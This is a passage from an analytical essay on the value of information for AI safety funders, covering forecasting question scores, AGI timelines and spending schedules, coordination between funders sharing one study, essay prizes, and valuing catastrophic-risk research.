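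For example, one forecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and saw a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, homes or the internet. The forecaster's estimate of the risk would rise to 10% if that happened and fall to about 0.05% if it didn't. By this measure, the question removes 25% of the forecaster's uncertainty, even though there is a 99.5% chance that the answer will only halve an already tiny estimate.

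### What the ninefold result means

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored on average nine times as high as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not significant.

The interview questions for 2030 still removed little of the forecasters' uncertainty, about 1.2% on average, compared with about 0.1% for the popular ones. The question about people losing access to money and elections scored highest for 2030, at 3.55%, but nearly all of that came from the forecaster described above. Without that person, its score would be about 0.5%, and the average for the new 2030 questions would fall by more than a third.

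It was also fairly easy for the questions designed to be informative to do better, because McCaslin and colleagues chose the comparison questions for their popularity. They say the result isn't surprising. People on forecasting sites often choose questions because the events themselves are important or interesting.

The forecasts behind the scores are also unreliable. Many forecasters at first contradicted themselves, giving answers that implied extinction together with a particular event was more likely than extinction overall. One forecaster's estimate of the risk rose from 1% in July 2023 to 4.2% in a follow-up survey in early 2024, a bigger proportional change than most events in the survey would have caused, judging by the group's average answers.

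A question's score depends heavily on who rates it. Eleven experts who were more worried about AI also rated some of the questions. The most informative question for them was whether the world would still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2070. Knowing the answer would remove 15% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.4% of the superforecasters'. For every question in the survey, at least one person in each group expected to learn little or nothing from the answer.

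### Large changes in belief with no decision value

The divergence does measure the value of information for one decision, which is what probability to report. Forecasters often compete under a logarithmic scoring rule, which rewards them for giving high probabilities to what happens. The formula gives the expected improvement in that score. Any change in belief changes the best number to report, so a forecaster always gains something from an informative answer. A grantmaker may gain nothing, because a change in belief changes a grant decision only if it crosses some threshold.

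The AI safety programme from the previous section beats its alternative whenever the risk is above 5%. Suppose the funder estimates the risk at 20%, which makes the programme worth 200 units, and a study is equally likely to raise that estimate to 34% or lower it to 6%. The study would remove 13% of the funder's uncertainty, twice as much as the superforecasters' best question. But both estimates are above 5%, so the funder would choose the programme either way, and the study is worth nothing for this decision.

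Now suppose two organisations could run the programme. An established one would produce the full 200 units. A new one has an even chance of producing 320 units or nothing, for an average of 160, so the funder picks the established one. Finding out whether the new one can do the work would gain 120 units half the time, so the information is worth 60 units. But it would score close to zero on the belief measure, because a single grant has too little influence on extinction risk for the finding to noticeably change the funder's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. People interviewed about the biggest warning signs of extinction wouldn't think to suggest it either.

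McCaslin and colleagues present question-writing as the first step in a cycle, and don't claim that their scores are enough to make a decision. In later steps, forecasters estimate how far particular policies would reduce the risk, and policymakers say whether the results are useful. Those steps would supply the options and the decision-maker. Until they are done, a high score is a reason to ask what a funder would do differently after each answer.

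### How fast to spend

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, started from funders' decision about how much to spend each year and how much to save. If AGI is decades away, savings can grow and pay for more work later, but if it is coming soon, they may be useless by the time it arrives. Cook asked how much a funder would gain from a better estimate of when AGI will arrive.

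The calculation uses a model from Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides each year's spending between research and influence over AI developers. Unspent money earns a return. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. The funder looks for the spending schedule *s* that maximises

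$$V(s) = \int_0^\infty f(t)\,q_s(t)\,e^{-\delta t}\,dt$$

Here *f*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, and *q*ₛ(*t*) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, given the spending so far. The discount rate δ accounts for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

Using their own guesses for the inputs, Cook and Corlouer found that the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital a year. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% at the time. The best spending schedule was usually 5% to 15% better than spending only the returns on the capital.

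Cook's extension gives the funder two possible beliefs about timelines: a short case, with a median AGI date of 2027, and a medium case, with a median of 2039, which was then the Metaculus community forecast. The model finds the best spending schedules for the funder's old and new mixtures of these beliefs, then evaluates both schedules under the new mixture. The difference in value is what the funder gains by updating its beliefs and adjusting its spending to match.

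For a funder that goes from being certain of one case to being certain of the other, the chance of success rose by 20% or 35%, depending on the direction. Cook also ran a version in which people or organisations choose when to stop building their skills and staff and "crunch", or put everything into direct work. The gains in that version were 18% and 45%. All these gains are proportional, so a 20% gain would turn a 30% chance of success into 36%.

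### Which mistake costs more?

Cook's post is inconsistent about which mistake about timelines a funder gains more from correcting. In the summary, a funder that wrongly expected medium timelines gains 40% by switching to the schedule for short ones, while a funder that made the opposite mistake gains 20%. Later, Cook writes that the gains are greater for people who are very confident in short timelines, and greatest when they are wrong and AI safety is hard.

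Either could be true in principle. A funder that saves for 2039 is left with money it can't use if AGI arrives in 2027, and one that spends heavily before 2027 loses years of growth if AGI is still a decade away. The larger gain rises from 35% in the money version of the model to 45% in the capacity version, and Cook attributes the capacity version's bigger gains partly to the higher cost of spending early. That cost falls on funders who wrongly expect short timelines, so the larger figure probably belongs to them, and the two figures are probably swapped in the summary. Cook published the model with adjustable inputs, so a funder that needed to know could rerun it.

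In one respect, the model's figures understate what someone could have gained by becoming convinced of short timelines. Cook thought funders in 2022 were spending too slowly even for medium timelines, so that person would have found the most useful spending still undone.

### Why small changes are worth so little

Cook found that a funder gains almost nothing when its confidence in short timelines changes by less than ten percentage points, and very little even when it rises from 40% to 60%.

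This is because a funder can adjust spending by small amounts. Close to the best schedule, spending slightly too much or too little loses little value, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. If a complete reversal of belief is worth 20% to 45%, then a ten-point change is worth about a hundredth of that, or 0.2% to 0.45%. This is only a rule of thumb, and in Cook's money version, some small increases in confidence in short timelines shift the funder much more sharply towards early spending.

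The same rule can turn Cook's figures into an expected value of information, which the post does not calculate. The 20% and 45% are the gains when a funder learns that it was completely wrong. For a funder that gives short timelines a probability *p* before the research, the value of learning the truth is roughly *kp*(1 − *p*), where *k* is the gain from a complete reversal. At 50% confidence, perfect information would raise the chance of success by about 5% to 11%. At 95% confidence, the increase would be only 1% to 2%. Cook's advice that people convinced of short timelines have the most to gain from studying the question therefore applies to people who are overconfident.

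An imperfect study is worth less. Cook gives the example of someone who is 60% confident in one of the two cases. They expect some further thinking to have a 25% chance of leaving their confidence unchanged, a 25% chance of lowering it to 20% and a 50% chance of raising it to 80%. Under the rule of thumb, that thinking would raise the chance of success by between 1.2% and 2.7%.

In the standard run of Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder has $4 billion, and 10% more money raises the chance of success by 4.7%. An improvement of 1.2% to 2.7% would therefore be worth roughly $100 million to $230 million to that funder, far more than a research project on timelines would cost.

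The price depends on parameters that Cook calls guesses, and Cook expects the gains to be lower in a more robust version of the model. Cook and Corlouer admit that they model other people's safety research poorly and that they keep features such as diminishing returns constant over time. They also assume a single funder, when in reality there are several and each could adjust only its own spending. Still, this model comes close to a complete value-of-information calculation, because every possible belief leads to a specific spending schedule.

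### Timelines in late 2026

Forecasts now differ by more than Cook's two cases did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AGI in 2050. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

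The definitions differ, and the panel answered in April and May 2026, before much of the evidence behind the November forecast was available. Todd's finding that experts have recently underestimated AI progress is another reason to expect AGI earlier than 2050. But a funder choosing between the two groups' forecasts faces a gap of about 23 years, compared with 12 years in Cook's model.

Cook's percentages don't apply to this gap. A funder that becomes convinced of a 2027 timeline today has about one year to find enough good grants and spend its money, compared with about five years for a funder convinced in December 2022. The starting point has also changed, because Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are now growing very quickly.

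The November update is a good test of whether news about timelines matters for this decision. It came mainly from an estimate by METR, the AI testing organisation, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of the forecasters had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A funder that already agreed with that forecast would have changed its spending schedule only modestly after the update, because it already planned to spend quickly. METR's estimate could change the schedule a great deal for a funder that agreed with the LEAP experts, if the funder believed it.

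### Choosing what to fund

The date of AGI also affects which grants are worth making, and the same information can have a very different value for that decision. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research group Forethought, compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" is the expected good that someone's resources would do if a particular scenario were true.

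People often argue that work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover should focus on short timelines, because the danger is greater and fewer people are prepared. Forethought accepts both points but thinks a world that avoids a takeover is likely to turn out 30% to 50% better if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a sudden transition in 2027 is more likely to leave power in very few hands. On that estimate, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

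Researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may achieve that larger reduction, so Forethought suggests that they focus on short timelines. But it thinks money has the most leverage on timelines towards the longer end of a range of two to ten years, because new projects take time to build and it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. With more time, funders might also pay for large amounts of AI labour under human control.

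Some grants suit only one end of that range. Outreach to school pupils and support for politicians starting out in junior offices are much less valuable if AI research is automated in 2027. Detailed plans for using today's safety techniques are most valuable if there is little time left.

Suppose a quick grant would produce 100 units only in the 2027 scenario, and a slow grant would produce 150 units only in the 2035 scenario. The trigger point is a 60% chance of the 2027 scenario, above which the quick grant is better. If a study raises the funder's estimate of that chance from 35% to 55%, the funder still chooses the slow grant and gains nothing from the study. If the study raises it from 55% to 65%, the funder switches to the quick grant and expects 65 units instead of 52.5, an improvement of about a quarter. In Cook's spending model, the same ten-point increase would typically have improved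 the result by less than half a percent.

Many real grants do some good in both scenarios. For example, researchers who prepare for short timelines could turn to other problems if AGI took longer. If the quick grant still produced 50 units in the 2035 scenario, the trigger point would fall to 50%, and the slow grant would not be the better choice at either of the funder's higher estimates. A timelines researcher can't tell which of these updates would be useful without knowing which grants the funder is considering.

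### Has funded forecasting changed decisions?

Funders have paid for a lot of forecasting, hoping it would improve decisions, and in 2026 they and the forecasters argued about whether it had. Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, estimated that effective altruist donors had spent nearly $100 million on it. Abramovitch could point to hens no longer kept in cages and malaria deaths that charities had prevented, but not to any decision about a comparable goal that forecasting had demonstrably improved. Abramovitch argued that forecasting keeps getting money because it is fun and part of the community's culture.

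*Forecasting is Not Overrated and It's Probably Funded Appropriately* (2026) replies that the early money for sites such as Metaculus and Manifold had an excellent return, because tens of thousands of people now use them for free every day. It puts Coefficient Giving's spending on forecasting at about $50 million over nearly a decade, and agrees that tens of millions more would probably not do much good. But the number of users is weak evidence that forecasts change decisions, because people can look up a forecast every day without acting on it.

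Rosenberg replied that the Forecasting Research Institute has informed AI companies' policies on what to do as their models become more capable, and has advised senior US national security officials, but can't publish most of the details. He added that Coefficient Giving has commissioned research from the institute to inform its grants. Another commenter objected that saying a forecast "informed" a policy doesn't show that the policy improved, and Rosenberg agreed that improvement was hard to show publicly. He also conceded that forecasting research has had far less impact than he had long hoped.

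The clearest public example is a modest one from the discussion of Abramovitch's post, where a commenter described using prediction markets on nuclear war to decide when to evacuate Lighthaven, a conference venue in California, and how many emergency bags to keep there. The commenter had also built a website that would text its subscribers if the markets' probability of a nuclear launch passed 90%. Unlike the larger claims, this example has a named decision-maker, a specific action and a trigger point, but it didn't change Abramovitch's mind.

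Lifland, whose timelines forecast appears above, agreed in the same discussion that the record of forecasting tournaments and markets isn't great so far. He thinks they could become quite useful as AGI gets closer and the important questions become easier to define. For now he prefers long investigations that mainly produce new ways of thinking about a problem. Such work might be more valuable than a forecast because it can suggest options nobody had considered, but that also makes its value harder to calculate in advance.

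Some forecasters blame the lack of results on where the money went. In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, one forecaster who has discussed forecasting reports with dozens of policy officials recalls that most laughed and said they had no time to read them. The Bank of England and the team that trains 50,000 British policy officials were interested in workshops, but the forecaster couldn't raise the money to run them. The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, told Abramovitch that most of its income comes from clients who want help with particular decisions. A client's payment is better evidence of usefulness than a citation, though clients sometimes pay for reassurance.

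Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 but still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. So forecasting now shares a budget with some of the AI work it is supposed to guide.

Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science research, suggested estimating what forecasts are worth to a large organisation by finding out which parts of its budget they inform and how much they improve the decisions there. If Coefficient Giving spends about $5 million a year on forecasting and commits $1 billion a year to AI safety, forecasts could pay for themselves by informing a tenth of that money and making it 5% more effective, or by informing 1% and making it 50% more effective. Vivalt didn't estimate the share informed or the improvement, but a funder could measure the share by recording which grants its staff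 would have decided differently without a forecast.

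## What happens when one finding changes many funders' minds?

Vivalt suggests valuing forecasts for one organisation's budget. Much research on AI risk is public, so several funders may act on the same finding. A calculation for one budget can then understate the finding's value because it ignores what the other funders gain, or overstate it if they all use the finding to fund the same thing.

### A model with one funder

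In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities built a model of research that aims to change where a funder gives. Estimates of this kind often stop at the amount of money influenced. The model goes on to estimate how much more good that money does:

$$D = q\,M\,T\left(\frac{1}{c_1}-\frac{1}{c_0}\right)$$

Here *M* is the money that a report could redirect each year, and *q* is the chance that it does so. The funder currently pays *c*₀ to avert one DALY and would pay *c*₁ after following the report's advice. *T*, the "years of counterfactual credit", is how long the funder would have taken to make the same change without the report. The result, *D*, is the number of extra DALYs averted. Dividing the project's cost by *D* gives the cost of averting one DALY through research.

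In one example, a funder spends $1 million a year on programmes that avert a DALY for $20,000, or 50 DALYs a year. A better programme would avert a DALY for $250, or 4,000 a year. Rethink Priorities estimates a 90% chance of producing a report that recommends a change and a 30% chance that the funder then acts on it. Its totals imply a 95% chance of finding such a funder to work with. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a *q* of about 26%. After a small deduction for the risk that the advice is wrong, the project averts about 1,000 extra DALYs if it is credited with one year of the improved spending. The project costs $88,000, or about $89 per extra DALY averted.

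The cost in the example looks too low. The example has two and a half people working for eight weeks, plus a quarter of a staff year to find the funder, at $181,000 per person per year. That comes to $115,000, the figure Rethink Priorities gives for a second example with the same staffing. The corrected result is about $115 per DALY. Rethink Priorities puts GiveWell's recommended charities at $50 to $100 per DALY, so the correction moves the research from inside that range to just above it.

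Even so, the project does nearly as well as those charities by moving money to a programme much worse than they are. Improving a weak funder's grants can be a good use of research money because there is so much to gain.

The estimate depends more on how many years of credit the research gets than on staffing. If the funder would have changed its mind six months later anyway, the $89 figure doubles to $178. If it would have taken five years, the figure falls to $18. Rethink Priorities says the number of years is extremely hard to estimate and warns against taking a funder's own account of it literally.

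The model also assumes a single actor, so it leaves out how one funder's grants affect another's. Rethink Priorities says the assumption that funders don't interact is false.

### Two funders and one study

Suppose two funders like the one in the first example each have $10 million and a choice between A's certain 100 units and an even chance of 180 from B. Assume for now that both options have room for all the money. A study that reveals whether B works is worth 40 units to each funder, so publishing it gains 80 units in total.

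At A's rate, those 80 units are worth $8 million. But a funder that counts only the improvement in its own grants will pay at most $4 million. If the study costs $5 million, neither funder will buy it, and together they will miss a net gain worth $3 million.

Economists call something like this study a public good. One funder can use the finding without leaving less of it for the other, and once it is published, nobody can keep it from those who didn't pay. With *n* funders, the study is worth buying if the sum of its values to them exceeds its cost *C*:

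$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i > C$$

A funder that looks only at its own budget asks whether its own *V*ᵢ exceeds *C*, which is much less likely when there are many small funders.

In AI safety, the test is easiest for the largest funder. Coefficient Giving expects to supply more than half of the roughly $1.8 billion that funders plan to give in 2026. If a finding improved every dollar equally, Coefficient Giving would get more than half of the benefit, so it could justify almost any study whose value to the field was twice its cost. Lightcone Commons, with $45 million, could justify only studies worth at least 40 times their cost.

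Philanthropic funders can do better than this, because they have reason to care about the good that other people's money does. A funder that fully shared the other's goals would value the study at 80 units and buy it alone. GiveWell already makes a modest allowance for this. For example, it added 20% to the value of the eyeglasses trial.

Funders who share goals can still disagree about who should pay, though. In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014), Alice and Bob would each fill a charity's funding gap if the other did not, but each would rather the other paid, so that they could give their own money to their second choice. Both therefore have a reason to hide their plans and wait. The same could happen with a $5 million study that both funders want. A commenter on the post pointed out that the problem mostly disappears if the two trust each other's judgement,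 since it then matters little whose money is left over.

A single finding may soon influence much more money. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. If some of them fund AI safety, the same finding will be worth more in total, but a small funder's share of the benefit will shrink.

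### When the better option fills up

Now suppose B has room for only $10 million, while A can still use all the money. Without the study, both funders choose A and produce 200 units. If the study shows that B works, one of them should switch, for a total of 280. If it shows that B fails, both stay with A. The average is 240, so the study adds 40 units, half as much as before.

That requires the funders to agree on who will switch. If both read the study and switch to B, the first $10 million produces 180 units and the second produces nothing, so the total when B works is 180, less than the 200 they would have produced without the study. Averaged over both results, the expected total is 190, which is 10 units lower than without the study, even if the study is free and perfectly accurate.

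| After a perfectly accurate study | Expected total (units) | Change from no study |
|---|---|---|
| B has room for both funders | 280 | +80 |
| B has room for one, and one funder switches | 240 | +40 |
| B has room for one, and each funder tosses a coin | 217.5 | +17.5 |
| B has room for one, and both funders switch | 190 | −10 |

The coin toss represents funders who know about the problem but can't talk to each other. *Philanthropic coordination*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a similar case. Two donors have $10,000 each and like the same two charities, each of which can use only $10,000. If both choose at random, they have a 50% chance of overfilling one charity and leaving the other with nothing.

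Good's theorem does not rule out the loss in the last row, because it assumes that reading the evidence leaves the options unchanged. Here, the second funder also reads the study, and its response changes what the first funder can achieve with its money.

Whether a rush does harm depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful. If the second $10 million in B produced 20 units instead of none, the study would break even. If it produced 60, still well below A's 100, the study would gain 20 units. So a finding does net harm only when the favoured option has very little room for more funding and the funders act at the same time. Both conditions are plausible in AI safety, where a promising research group may have only a few staff and a funder can approve $10 million in 12 days.

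Researchers have studied the same problem in road traffic. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, ask whether drivers who learn about extra routes can have longer journeys. *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Routing Games* (2016) finds that telling some commuters about an incident can improve traffic significantly, while telling too many can be counterproductive. In the funding example, telling only one funder would produce the full 40 units. Unlike drivers competing for the same road, funders with similar goals gain nothing by crowding each other out, so they have more reason to tell each other their plans.

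Some evidence suggests that funders respond to each other by spreading out. According to an analysis published by VoxEU, when the US National Institutes of Health spends more on a disease, other governments and funders change their budgets in response, so total funding for the disease rises by less than the extra American money. Some of the evidence in the analysis fits free riding, and some of the resulting shifts may not be best for the world as a whole, according to the same analysis. But those funders were reacting to budgets they could see, and two funders reacting to a new report in the same month can't yet see each other's.

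### Counting the same gain twice

Interviews with the funders would not reveal the loss. Suppose B works and both funders rushed into it. Each reports that the study led it to replace a grant worth 100 units with one worth 180. The research group adds up the two gains and claims 160 units, when in fact the total fell by 20. Applying Rethink Priorities' formula to each funder separately would lead to the same kind of error, because each calculation treats B as though nobody else were funding it.

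Credit can also exceed the real gain when nothing has gone wrong. In the earlier case where B has room for everyone, the study gains 80 units on average. The research group claims all 80, since none of that gain would exist without its study. Each of the two funders claims the 40 units that would be lost if it hadn't taken part. The three claims add up to 160 units, twice the real gain.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these claims don't contradict each other. What would have happened without one party is a different question from what would have happened without all of them. Each claim can be true, but adding them together is a mistake. A donor who compares three organisations' annual reports may well make it.

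*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) proposes a way to divide the credit so that the shares sum to the total value. A party's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the example, the research group would get 40 units and each funder 20, for a total of 80.

Sempere argues that people who maximise their individual impact can get stuck with a bad result. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They could jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. If both back the joint project, all 15 units depend on each of them, so each counts an impact of 15 instead of 10. But the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. The Shapley value credits each of them with 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so it favours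 the separate projects.

The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a bill, though, than for deciding whether to pay for a study, where it can mislead. Sempere uses the example of Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus. Either would have done it without the other, so neither made a difference alone, and the Shapley value gives each half of the credit, which seems fair as history. But a funder that knows one group is about to publish a finding gains nothing by paying a second group to reach it at the same time, even though the second group would earn half the credit. The funder should ask what its money changes given what everyone else will do.

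### When everyone makes the same mistake

If the two funders both rely on the 80%-accurate study from the first example instead of a perfect one, and B again has room for both, each expects 122 units, for a total of 244. The expected total is also 244 if each funder commissions its own 80%-accurate study and the studies' errors are independent.

The difference is how often both funders fail together. If they share a study, there is a 10% chance that it recommends B and B fails, leaving both with nothing. If they use separate studies, both studies have to be wrong for this to happen, and the chance is only 2%. A funder that counts every success equally has no reason to care about this. It matters if the first success is worth more than the second, for example because one working safety technique would be enough.

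Sharing the results of separate studies is better still. If each funder sees both studies and chooses B only when they agree on it, the expected total rises to 247.2 units, and the chance that both get nothing stays at 2%. The increase of 3.2 units is worth $320,000, so a second study at $500,000 would not pay for itself with two funders, but it would with four.

Research on hiring suggests that a shared source can do more damage when decision-makers choose from the same pool. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers can make worse choices overall when they all screen applicants with the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any one of them would use alone. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) finds that the damage is limited in a more general version of that model, where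 the best possible overall result is at most twice as good as what the employers achieve by acting separately.

They describe this as close to optimal, but a factor of two can be large compared with the value of a study. In the two-funder example with limited room, the study is worth 40 units on top of 200. A loss well within the factor of two could be several times larger than that gain.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that a common source can combine many estimates. In its simulations, employers did best when they shared one system that pooled many independent estimates of each candidate. They did almost as well when each used a separate estimate, and worst when they all shared a single one. The separate estimates together contained as much information as the pooled ones, but each employer used only a small part of it.

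Grant applicants, like job applicants, are more likely to be rejected everywhere when evaluators rely on the same assessment. Suppose five funders each have a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. The chance that all five reject it is about 3% if they judge independently, but 50% if they all rely on one assessment. Robert Miles's videos got early support because one fund's team disagreed with other funders about technical communication.

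The effect reverses for a grant that might do harm. If each of the five funders has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, a shared assessment keeps the risk at 10%, but independent judgement raises it to 41% because the grant needs only one funder. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Funders therefore have more reason to share assessments of policy grants, where harm is a bigger worry, than of small technical projects, which usually do no worse than fail.

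Several reports that agree may still amount to one piece of evidence. If two independent studies, each 80% accurate, both favour B, its chance of working rises from 50% to 94%. If both studies rest on the same expert survey and share its errors, the chance rises only to 80%. The November timelines update described in the previous section came mainly from one METR estimate, so a funder that reads three forecasts based on it should not count them as three independent pieces of evidence.

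Funders may also depend on the same source of money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a further $40 billion a year for Coefficient Giving depends on two stock-market listings. If several funders' budgets fall at once, a finding that looked valuable because it could redirect all of them will redirect much less money.

### Paying people to change a funder's mind

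Two funders have offered money to people who could change their beliefs about AI risk. The first was the Future Fund, in September 2022. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead set out the probabilities that the fund wanted people to challenge. These probabilities were his own and did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team.

| Question | Starting probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
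|---|---|---|---|
| Would loss of control of AGI cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future, if AGI arrives by 2070? | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2100? | 60% | 30% | not offered |

The fund also offered $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of these questions, or the standard critique of its position. At least six entries would each win $15,000 or more. Beckstead wrote that better answers could stop the fund from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars. The prizes were small by comparison. An essay that redirected $200 million would be worth $1.5 million if that money did 0.75% more good as a result.

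But the prizes rewarded the size of the change in belief, regardless of its effect on grants. An essay that moved the first probability from 15% to 35% would have won $500,000 even if every AI grant stayed the same. One commenter pointed out that the prizes left out easier ways to change the fund's priorities. Persuading the fund to cut its risk estimate by a factor of ten would be very hard, but it might be much easier to argue that solving alignment would cost ten times more than expected, which would have the same effect on cost-effectiveness. An essay arguing that the fund was right about AI risk but working on the wrong parts of it would not have won any of the main prizes either. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

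A persuasive but mistaken essay could also have won. The fund arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries independently, but under Beckstead's rules the panel could only add winners that the fund had overlooked and could not cancel a prize for a bad argument.

The test was never completed. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, the Future Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy then announced a smaller contest, partly to encourage people who had already started writing for the Future Fund's contest to publish their work.

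Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in six essay prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. Entrants had to address either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for the first and about 5% to 50% for the second. Two thirds of the marks were for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one third were for clarifying concepts. An essay could therefore win by identifying useful further research, without changing anyone's probabilities.

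Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists Bates's essay on AI risk among the third-prize winners. The contest drew 135 entries. Open Philanthropy separately awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, calling the tournament the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had not funded the tournament, but had since recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

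The announcement mentions no grant that changed as a result. When asked how far the contest had moved Open Philanthropy, its organiser replied that the winning essays had not shifted the judges' views a great deal overall. The contest could still have been worthwhile, since most research worth buying doesn't change the decision. A 5% chance of making one year's $168 million of AI grants do 3% more good would be worth about $250,000, which is slightly more than the six prizes cost but not enough to also cover much of the judges' time.

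Most of the winning essays argued for less concern about AI, and some readers concluded that Open Philanthropy had become less worried. Its views had barely changed, but smaller funders could have lowered their own concern because they thought the largest funder had done so.

### Sharing the cost and dividing the grants

The $5 million study becomes worthwhile for both funders if they split the cost, since each then pays $2.5 million for information worth $4 million to it. Each can make its payment conditional on the other's, so that neither has to commit first. Negotiation is harder with a dozen funders, but they could contribute in proportion to their budgets, since funders with larger budgets usually gain more from the answer.

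A standing research group can spread the cost without negotiating anew for every study. GiveWell is the clearest example outside AI. Brown and colleagues report that the trials GiveWell paid for have affected tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. But GiveWell controls most of that money, so it can see when a programme has all the funding it can use and stop sending more. A group that publishes reports for independent AI safety funders has no such control.

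To show that one report changed several funders' decisions, someone would need to know what each would have done without it and whether they ended up funding the same thing. Funders could make this possible by recording their intended grants before an important report comes out. These records would also help prevent funders from rushing to fund the same thing.

GiveWell has dealt with a small version of the problem. In 2014 it thought that the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity, could use at most $6.3 million. A donor who planned to give $1 million thought the limit should be $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the gift, it would have recommended that other donors give $1 million less, and the charity would still have received $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet, the charity would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million,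 halfway between these totals, so that the donor would not regret telling GiveWell about the gift.

GiveWell also asked Good Ventures, the foundation that funds its largest grants, to announce those grants before the main season for individual donations. Otherwise Good Ventures could have waited and topped up each charity to a fixed total, which would have made other donors' choices meaningless. In a conversation recorded in Open Philanthropy (2016), the economist S. Nageeb Ali considered splitting the funding a defensible solution. Splitting lets one large funder act first and others respond, without the large funder having to speak to each one.

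Larger-scale coordination needs somebody to track commitments. Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, have agreed to work together on making AI usable in more languages. A secretariat will track what each has promised, and the Gates Foundation may encourage partners to fill large gaps. The coalition is too new to have results, and its partners already agree on what they want.

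AI safety funders agree on much less, but they could share their plans without settling their disagreements about risk. In the two-funder example with limited room, both funders can support B. If each puts $5 million into B and $5 million into A, the total when B works is 280 units, the same as when one of them switches completely. Coordinating instead of rushing adds 50 units on average, worth $5 million at A's rate. A phone call between the funders after the study comes out could therefore be worth more than the study.

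## What have analysts calculated for catastrophic risks and for research in general?

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) is the most complete attempt to value information about global catastrophic risks (GCRs), the risks of events that could badly damage or destroy civilisation. Barrett assumes that funders have already solved the coordination problem, so that one very well-funded decision-maker, or several acting together, can choose among ways to reduce these risks. He then asks how much this decision-maker should pay to learn how large each risk is and how well each remedy works.

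### Risk reduction per dollar

To compare a remedy's benefits with its cost, analysts usually express both in money, which requires putting a price on lives. Barrett thinks this may be inappropriate for catastrophes on such a scale. Published estimates of the value of preventing one range from $10 billion to infinity, so the choice of estimate would determine the result.

Barrett avoids putting a price on catastrophe by treating every event above some threshold of severity as equally bad. The loss *L* is then the same for all catastrophes and cancels out when comparing remedies, much as the value of a dollar of cash cancelled out of GiveWell's calculation for a $2 million study. Barrett scores each remedy by how much it lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar.

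These scores can rank remedies, but they can't show whether any is a better use of money than malaria nets. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) instead puts a money value on halving all human-made catastrophic risks, so that governments can compare this with their other spending. It values the reduction in risk, whereas Barrett examines the value of knowing more before trying to reduce the risk.

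Let Δ be the amount by which an option lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe, and *c* its cost. The subscript *b* marks the option that the decision-maker would choose before the research, and *a* the one it would choose after. Research improves the choice but adds a cost *w*. Barrett reasons that the decision-maker should be willing to pay for research up to the point where cost-effectiveness, with the research bill included, is no better than it would have been without the research:

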